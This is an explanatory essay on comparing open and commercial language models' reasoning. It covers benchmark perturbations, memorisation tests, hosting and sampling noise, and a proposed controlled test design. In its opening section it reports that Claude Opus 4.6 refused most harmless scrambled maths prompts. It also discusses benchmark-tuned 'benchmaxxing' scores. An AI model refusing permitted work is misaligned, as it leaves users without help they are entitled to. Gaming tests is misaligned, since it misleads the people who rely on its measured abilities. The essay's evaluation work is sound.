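One direct comparison does seem to support the common impression. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and scrambled the text in 13 ways. In one version, they reversed the letters in each word, so that "find the least prime" became "dnif eht tsael emirp". In others, they mixed two problems together or wrote the text back and forth across a grid. The mathematics stayed the same, and the prompt included instructions for undoing nearly all of the changes.

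Averaged over the 13 changes, accuracy dropped by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It dropped by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, two open reasoning models. It also dropped by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, but for a different reason. Claude refused most of the prompts that involved rearranged symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules.

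Some open models got stuck in loops while decoding the text, and some lost track of the problem. Text broken into single letters was especially hard, probably because it reaches a model as an unfamiliar sequence of tokens. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to zero on some of these changes. Gemini was affected too, solving 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth in rows but 65% when it ran up and down in columns. Qwen3-30B solved 16% with rows and about 1% with columns.

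A model that fails to decode the text may still be able to reason about the mathematics, so Golikov and colleagues ran another test with ordinary text. They gave the models several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open models did worse on a problem that came after others, while the commercial models were less affected. As three of the open models worked on the last problem, their middle and later layers still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems. The researchers argue that a model's own earlier working distracts it. This is plausible, but they did not test whether removing that attention restored accuracy.

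The choice of models weakens the comparison between open and commercial models. The open models had between 7 and 120 billion parameters and mostly date from 2025, whereas the commercial models were among the strongest of early 2026. Golikov and colleagues did not test the largest open models, such as Kimi K2.6. In the scrambling test, they counted an answer as wrong if it reached a limit of about 32,000 tokens, so a model that was decoding correctly but slowly could be marked wrong. The results show that some mid-sized open models are fragile and that two of the best commercial models are much less so.

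### Chains of thought from 17 open models

Longer samples of writing from commercial and open models might show whether they work differently. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* describes *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, which analysed 171,485 chains of thought. The study labelled 28 elements of thinking, such as setting goals, checking steps and working backwards from the goal, and compared the models' chains of thought with 54 recordings of people thinking aloud.

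On well-defined problems such as mathematics, the models used a fairly wide range of these elements. On open-ended ones, such as moral dilemmas, they mostly worked one step at a time, although successful attempts tended to be more varied. People stepped back to assess their progress or changed their approach more often than the models did. In a checkerboard puzzle, one person gave a short argument based on the colours of the squares, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 7,000 tokens, much of it a list of coordinates, before reaching a similar idea.

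This seems to support the claim that open models follow templates, but it doesn't show whether commercial models do the same, because all 17 models in the study were open. The researchers suggest that open models may have picked up the habit from training on text that other models wrote, and they don't settle whether commercial models share it. Outsiders can't easily check, since companies such as OpenAI don't reveal their models' full reasoning.

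The study did find large differences among the open models. The researchers turned the patterns from successful attempts into instructions, such as to select the relevant information before organising it. With these instructions, several models, including Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, improved, in some cases by more than 20% of their original accuracy. Weaker ones, such as Hermes-3-Llama-3-8B, often got worse. The stronger models may have had useful methods that they didn't use without prompting, or the instructions may have helped them retrieve a better template.

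### Differences within each group

A company may sell a small, cheap model alongside its best one, and both count as commercial. In Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158 and its GPT-5.4 nano, released a month earlier, scored 146. Kimi K2.6, a leading open model from the same spring, scored 152. The gap between the two OpenAI models was about twice the gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6.

The companies' strongest models also differ widely from one another on programming tests. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tests whether a model's changes to a program are good enough for its maintainers to accept. On the hardest tasks in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, GPT-5.5 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. Kimi K2.6, the best open model, scored 3.8%, so Gemini was much closer to Kimi than to Claude. Claude also led Kimi by a wide margin on the two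 easier sets, 34.3% to 16% and 51.8% to 37%.

Open models can also outscore commercial ones. In DeepSWE results from earlier in 2026, which used the same surrounding software for every model, the open Kimi K2.6 solved 24% of the tasks, while the commercial Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 10%. Among the other models, the commercial Claude Opus 4.6 solved 28% and the open DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 8%. Scores varied so widely within both groups that knowing whether a model was open would have helped little in predicting its score.

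Commercial models also differ greatly in how consistently they solve easy problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) uses groups of four similar questions that people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its reliability chart covers 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including small, fast ones. Nearly every model could solve almost every group at least some of the time, but the share of groups that a model solved consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Most of the remaining errors came from misreading pictures, so the result is better evidence of uneven reliability than of template matching.

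Commercial models can also show the pattern that people call benchmaxxing when a test changes. On FrontierCode 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and Gemini 4 Argon 47.5%, a gap of seven points. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports scores of 45.5% for Claude and 26.3% for Gemini on the newer version, a gap of 19 points. The new tasks are harder by design, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average, and a weaker model may lose more as tasks get harder. If Gemini were an open model, many people would probably take its larger drop as a sign that it had been tuned to the old test, but the greater difficulty of a new test should also be considered when an open model's score falls.

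Published scores have raised similar doubts about commercial models. Marie (2026) notes in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that companies' own scores from September 2026 rank Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 above GPT-6 at coding, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie does not believe this ranking and complains that the companies say too little about how they ran the tests.

Most of the variation in models' scores across many benchmarks comes from general capability, so a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI removed this common factor and named the main remaining pattern after Claude, a single company's family of models. If commercial models reasoned and open models only fitted, one might have expected that pattern to separate those two groups instead.

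## What a comparison without controls can and cannot show

People often judge models on much less evidence than a benchmark provides. Suppose someone gives the same five puzzles to a commercial chatbot and an open model. The chatbot solves four and explains its solutions neatly. The open model solves two, and one of its wrong answers is the famous answer to a similar riddle. The person concludes that the chatbot reasons and the open model fits.

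That could be true, but the two systems differ in many other ways, and any of those differences could produce these replies even if both models solve problems by much the same method.

### What else differs

| What may differ | How it could lead to the same replies |
|---|---|
| Training data | The chatbot had seen four of the puzzles before, so the apparent reasoner was recalling answers |
| Size | Both models follow the same procedure, but the smaller one makes more slips |
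| Further training | The chatbot has learned to answer questions, while the open model is a base model that only continues text |
| Thinking budget | The chatbot writes a long chain of thought first, and the open model has thinking switched off |
| Hidden instructions | The company's instructions tell the chatbot to watch for trick questions |
| Tools | The chatbot looks up the puzzles or writes a program to solve them |
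| Silent updates | The company recently trained the chatbot on such puzzles without changing its name |
| Hosting provider | The service that runs the open model cuts its replies short |
| Random sampling | The chatbot was lucky |

Luck alone could easily explain the result. If two models each solve 60% of such puzzles on average, their scores on a set of five will differ by two or more about a third of the time.

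Thinking budgets and hidden instructions can change how well a model seems to reason even when the model stays the same. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. Anthropic first lowered the default thinking effort. A bug then kept deleting Claude's earlier thinking in some sessions, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Finally, Anthropic added a hidden instruction to keep replies short, which caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. Customers who used the same models through the API, which lets other programs call a model, were not affected.

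The API and the chat page can also give different results when nothing has gone wrong. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions through both channels to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All seven scored lower on the chat page, by 3.4 points on average. On BBQ, a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the chat page (90.8% to 93.9%). Adding the companies' presumed hidden instructions to the API requests hardly reduced the differences. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that both channels used the same version of each model, so version differences may explain part of the gap.

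Many companies host open models, and some do it badly. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* calls the host the biggest source of variation in scores, especially for open models. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off replies, and some allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. One never received the thinking-effort setting for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so the model did equally well at all three levels. Moonshot found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts of its Kimi models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd scores users reported to wrong sampling settings. Commercial services also have faults, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that intermittently made Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025. The company at first found it hard to distinguish their effects from normal variation in user feedback.

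Silent updates are harder for a user to notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model services every hour for more than four months. They sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to the most likely first tokens of a reply. They found 37 probable changes, 34 of them in services running open models. The method works only where a service reveals these probabilities, and many commercial services don't, so the result doesn't show that open models change more often. A change may also come from new hardware or software, even if the model's parameters stay the same.

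Some updates affect behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. They found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Two people who disagree about a chatbot may therefore have tested different versions of it.

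Random sampling affects results even in large tests. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models 30 times on each of six tasks. On one task, o4-mini beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs, so a single run could have ranked them the wrong way round. When they tested different ways of prompting a model, its scores varied about as much when it always chose its most probable token as when it sampled randomly.

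Differences between whole runs explained only 0.6% of the variation in the models' scores on individual questions. The difficulty of the questions, and which models were good at which ones, explained far more. About a quarter of the variation remained unexplained, and some of that is probably luck on single questions. In a test with five puzzles, the choice of puzzles is therefore at least as big a concern as an unlucky run, and repeating the same five doesn't fix an unrepresentative choice.

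### Selective reporting and neat explanations

Suppose 1,000 people each give five puzzles to a model that solves 90% of them. About nine of these people will see it fail at least three. If only those nine post their results, readers will see nine separate reports that seem to show the model can't reason.

Developers and researchers can mislead in the opposite direction by reporting their best run. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) describes a test of models under 16 random seeds, numbers that fix a program's random choices. With certain seeds, some small models matched or beat larger ones. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of three points across runs, the best of 16 is typically about five points above the model's average.

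A neat explanation is also weak evidence, since it may not describe how the model reached its answer. The comparison may be unfair, because companies often hide the false starts of commercial models, while those of open models are visible. False starts can be a good sign if the model corrects them.

Judges also differ in which answers they prefer. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) measured how AI judges' scores varied with the length of an answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to give longer answers lower scores (a correlation of −0.18), while SmolLM2, a small open model, gave them higher ones (0.23). The study did not test people or chains of thought, but people may well have similar preferences. Labels can also affect verdicts. *MARO* (2026) cites an experiment in which extra information about an answer changed AI judges' verdicts, usually without the judges acknowledging it. Someone who already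 believes that commercial models reason should therefore grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

### A small model that memorised the test

Another experiment by Apartsin and Aperstein shows how much a controlled comparison can add. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, to memorise 200 questions from SciQ, a public set of science questions. They then tested it on those questions and on 100 new ones of the same kind. The table gives the share of correct answers.

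| Model | 200 public questions | 100 fresh questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before this training | 0.625 | 0.53 | 0.095 |
| Qwen after memorising the public questions | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.845 | 0.81 | 0.035 |

The public questions alone would put the tiny Qwen model well ahead of GPT-4o mini. On the fresh questions the order is reversed.

Not all of the trained model's 0.26 difference comes from memorisation, because Qwen already did 0.095 better on the public questions before the training. Subtracting that leaves

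$$(1.00-0.74)-(0.625-0.53)=0.26-0.095=0.165.$$

Apartsin and Aperstein round 0.095 to 0.10 and report 0.16. Comparing the improvements gives the same figure. Training raised Qwen's score by 0.375 on the public questions and by 0.21 on the fresh ones. The 0.21 must reflect something more general, such as better knowledge of science or of the answer format, and the remaining 0.165 is the extra benefit of having seen the questions. The model may have recalled all 200 answers, including many it could have given anyway, so the figure doesn't mean that it recalled only 16% of them.

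The calculation assumes that, without memorisation, training would have helped equally on both sets and left the difference at 0.095. That may be wrong, because GPT-4o mini's difference is only 0.035, which suggests that stronger models gain less from the easier set. If Qwen's difference would also have shrunk to 0.035 as it improved, the share due to memorisation would be 0.225. The original Qwen model may also have already seen some SciQ questions, in which case the calculation counts only the memorisation that this experiment added.

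The samples are small, and the paper gives no error bars for these scores. If the scores were independent, the 0.165 would have a standard error of about 0.07, so the true figure could be from about 0.02 to 0.31. The uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller because both of Qwen's tests use the same questions. GPT-4o mini's lead of 0.07 on the fresh questions could also be due to chance.

Still, the experiment can separate memorisation from skill because the researchers had the same model before and after exposure to the test. Someone who compares a commercial chatbot with an open model has no unexposed copy of either.

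### Why a lack of evidence means different things

Outsiders can check some models for memorised answers much more thoroughly than others. They can search Olmo 3's training data for test questions, or let the openly released base version of a model such as ERNIE generate text until it reproduces some. Companies rarely release the training data or base version of a commercial model, so outsiders mostly have to prompt the finished chatbot, which is trained to stop after answering.

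Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, used a method that works on both commercial and open models. They took 513 questions from MMLU, hid one wrong option in each, and asked the model to supply the missing text. GPT-4o reproduced the hidden option exactly in 15.6% of cases, compared with 13.1% for Llama-3.3-70B and 21.4% for Qwen3-235B, which are both open models. This suggests that all three had some exposure to the questions, with no clear divide between commercial and open models. But some options are easy to guess. If a question offers "both", "only the first" and "only the second", the missing option is probably "neither".

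Reddy and Karmakar's headline result, that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorisation, is much less convincing. It includes looser matches and results from a second test, in which the model had to fill in a word missing from the question. They compare the results with picking a word at random, but a language model can often guess a missing word from context, even in text it has never seen.

Finding no leak therefore means less when the test is weak. As a made-up example, suppose that before testing, a commercial model and an open model each have a 50% chance of having trained on a benchmark. If there is a leak, searching the open model would find it 80% of the time, while questioning the commercial model would reveal it only 10% of the time. If both tests find nothing, the chance of a leak falls to about 17% for the open model but only to about 47% for the commercial one. So finding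 leaks only in open models is weak evidence that commercial models have fewer.

### Base models and right answers

Base models are useful for finding leaks, but Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that these models are poor subjects for tests of reasoning, because a plausible continuation of a text may be wrong. Textbooks sometimes give a wrong answer to explain the mistake. A base model that continues a multiple-choice question in this style might write "C" and then explain why C is wrong. A program that reads only the first letter would count this as a failure to reason, although the model may not have been trying to answer correctly.

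Right answers can mislead too. Chan and colleagues gave 13 open base models 7,600 pairs of prompts like these:

- If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,
- If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore,

Most of the models usually completed the first prompt with "Sam made dinner", which follows, and the second with "Ann had lunch", which doesn't, since Sam might have made dinner even if Ann hadn't had lunch. A model can produce both completions by simply picking the name that has appeared only once and copying the words that came after it. These models would have scored high on a logic test that used only the first kind of prompt.

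Chan and colleagues discuss some good objections. Developers often include worked questions and answers in a base model's training data, and prompts can lead base models to follow instructions. A base model's scores also often predict how well it will do after further training. Chan and colleagues accept that such scores are useful for tracking development, but say that an improvement after further training could come from better reasoning or just from a greater tendency to answer the question.

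Their argument shows that one can't take a base model's mistakes at face value, but it doesn't show that base models lack sound procedures. They call a base model's correct conclusions incidental because it wasn't trained for correctness. But Yue and colleagues found valid working in a base model, which suggests that a model can learn a procedure it wasn't trained for. The person with five puzzles would do better to compare two models that have both been trained to answer questions.

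### A minimum design

A sound test of the claim about the chatbot and the open model could give both of them 100 puzzles and an altered version of each, in which the familiar answer is wrong. The tester should first write down a prediction that could turn out to be false. One such prediction is that the open model's accuracy will drop at least 15 points more than the chatbot's on the altered puzzles, and that most of the open model's new errors will be the familiar answers.

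If the chatbot then falls from 92% to 88% and the open model from 80% to 60%, the drops are 4 and 20 points, and the first part of the prediction holds. If the open model falls only from 80% to 76%, it is weaker than the chatbot but shows no greater dependence on familiar puzzles. Comparing the drops removes the effect of anything that lowers a model's accuracy equally on both versions, much as subtracting the clean model's difference did in the SciQ experiment.

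The tester should compare each puzzle with its own altered version and run every puzzle several times. Wang and colleagues used five runs and sent each question through both channels within seconds, so that an update was unlikely to affect only one. Potatmitis and colleagues calculate that testers need at least nine runs to tell whether scores vary too much for a five-point difference to be reliable. But more runs don't make up for too few puzzles. If altering a puzzle changes the outcome for about one in five, the difference between the two drops has a standard error of roughly six points with 100 pairs. A difference of less than about 12 points could then easily be due to chance.

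Both models need the same tools and enough tokens to finish. The tester should also count cut-off replies separately, because they can look like failures of reasoning. In Reddy and Karmakar's tests, DeepSeek-R1 got 29% of ordinary four-option questions right, barely better than guessing and far below the other models. They attribute this to an unusual kind of memorisation. A simpler explanation is that a token limit cut off its long chains of thought, but they don't report what limit they used. However, Potatmitis and colleagues found that raising the effort setting on three models made replies longer without reliably improving scores.

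People should check the altered puzzles by solving them without seeing the official answers. If careful people disagree about an answer, the puzzle can't show which model reasons. Letting one of the tested models write the alterations is also risky. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases for Reddy and Karmakar's study, and its own accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.7% on them, while accuracy fell for four of the other five models. With about 100 questions this could be chance, but GPT-4o's own wording may also be easier for it. Automatic grading should be checked too. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,280 replies, mostly ones that the software had marked wrong or couldn't read, and agreed with it on 98.7%.

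Even a clear result from this design would apply only to these two models. It could show that the open model depends more on familiar puzzles, but not whether the cause is its size, its data or its further training. To draw conclusions about open models in general, the tester would need many models of each kind, with similar sizes and release dates.

### What informal comparisons are good for

A single reply can show that a model is able to do something. If a model solves a new problem and someone can check every step, it can solve at least one such problem, however it found the solution. One clear mistake shows that a model isn't perfectly reliable. We can't tell from either result how often the model will succeed, or whether another model would do better.

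Informal comparisons are also a reasonable way to choose a tool. Someone who wants help with contracts can try two chatbots on a few dozen old contracts and keep the one that does better. The hidden instructions, tools and thinking budget don't invalidate this comparison, because the person will use the whole product. The comparison is worth repeating from time to time, since the product may change.

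Unplanned observations can also reveal problems that formal tests miss. When users complained about Claude Code in 2026, Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. Moonshot began investigating other hosts after people reported strange benchmark scores. In both cases the users were right that something was wrong, but only controlled tests showed that the fault was in the software around the model.
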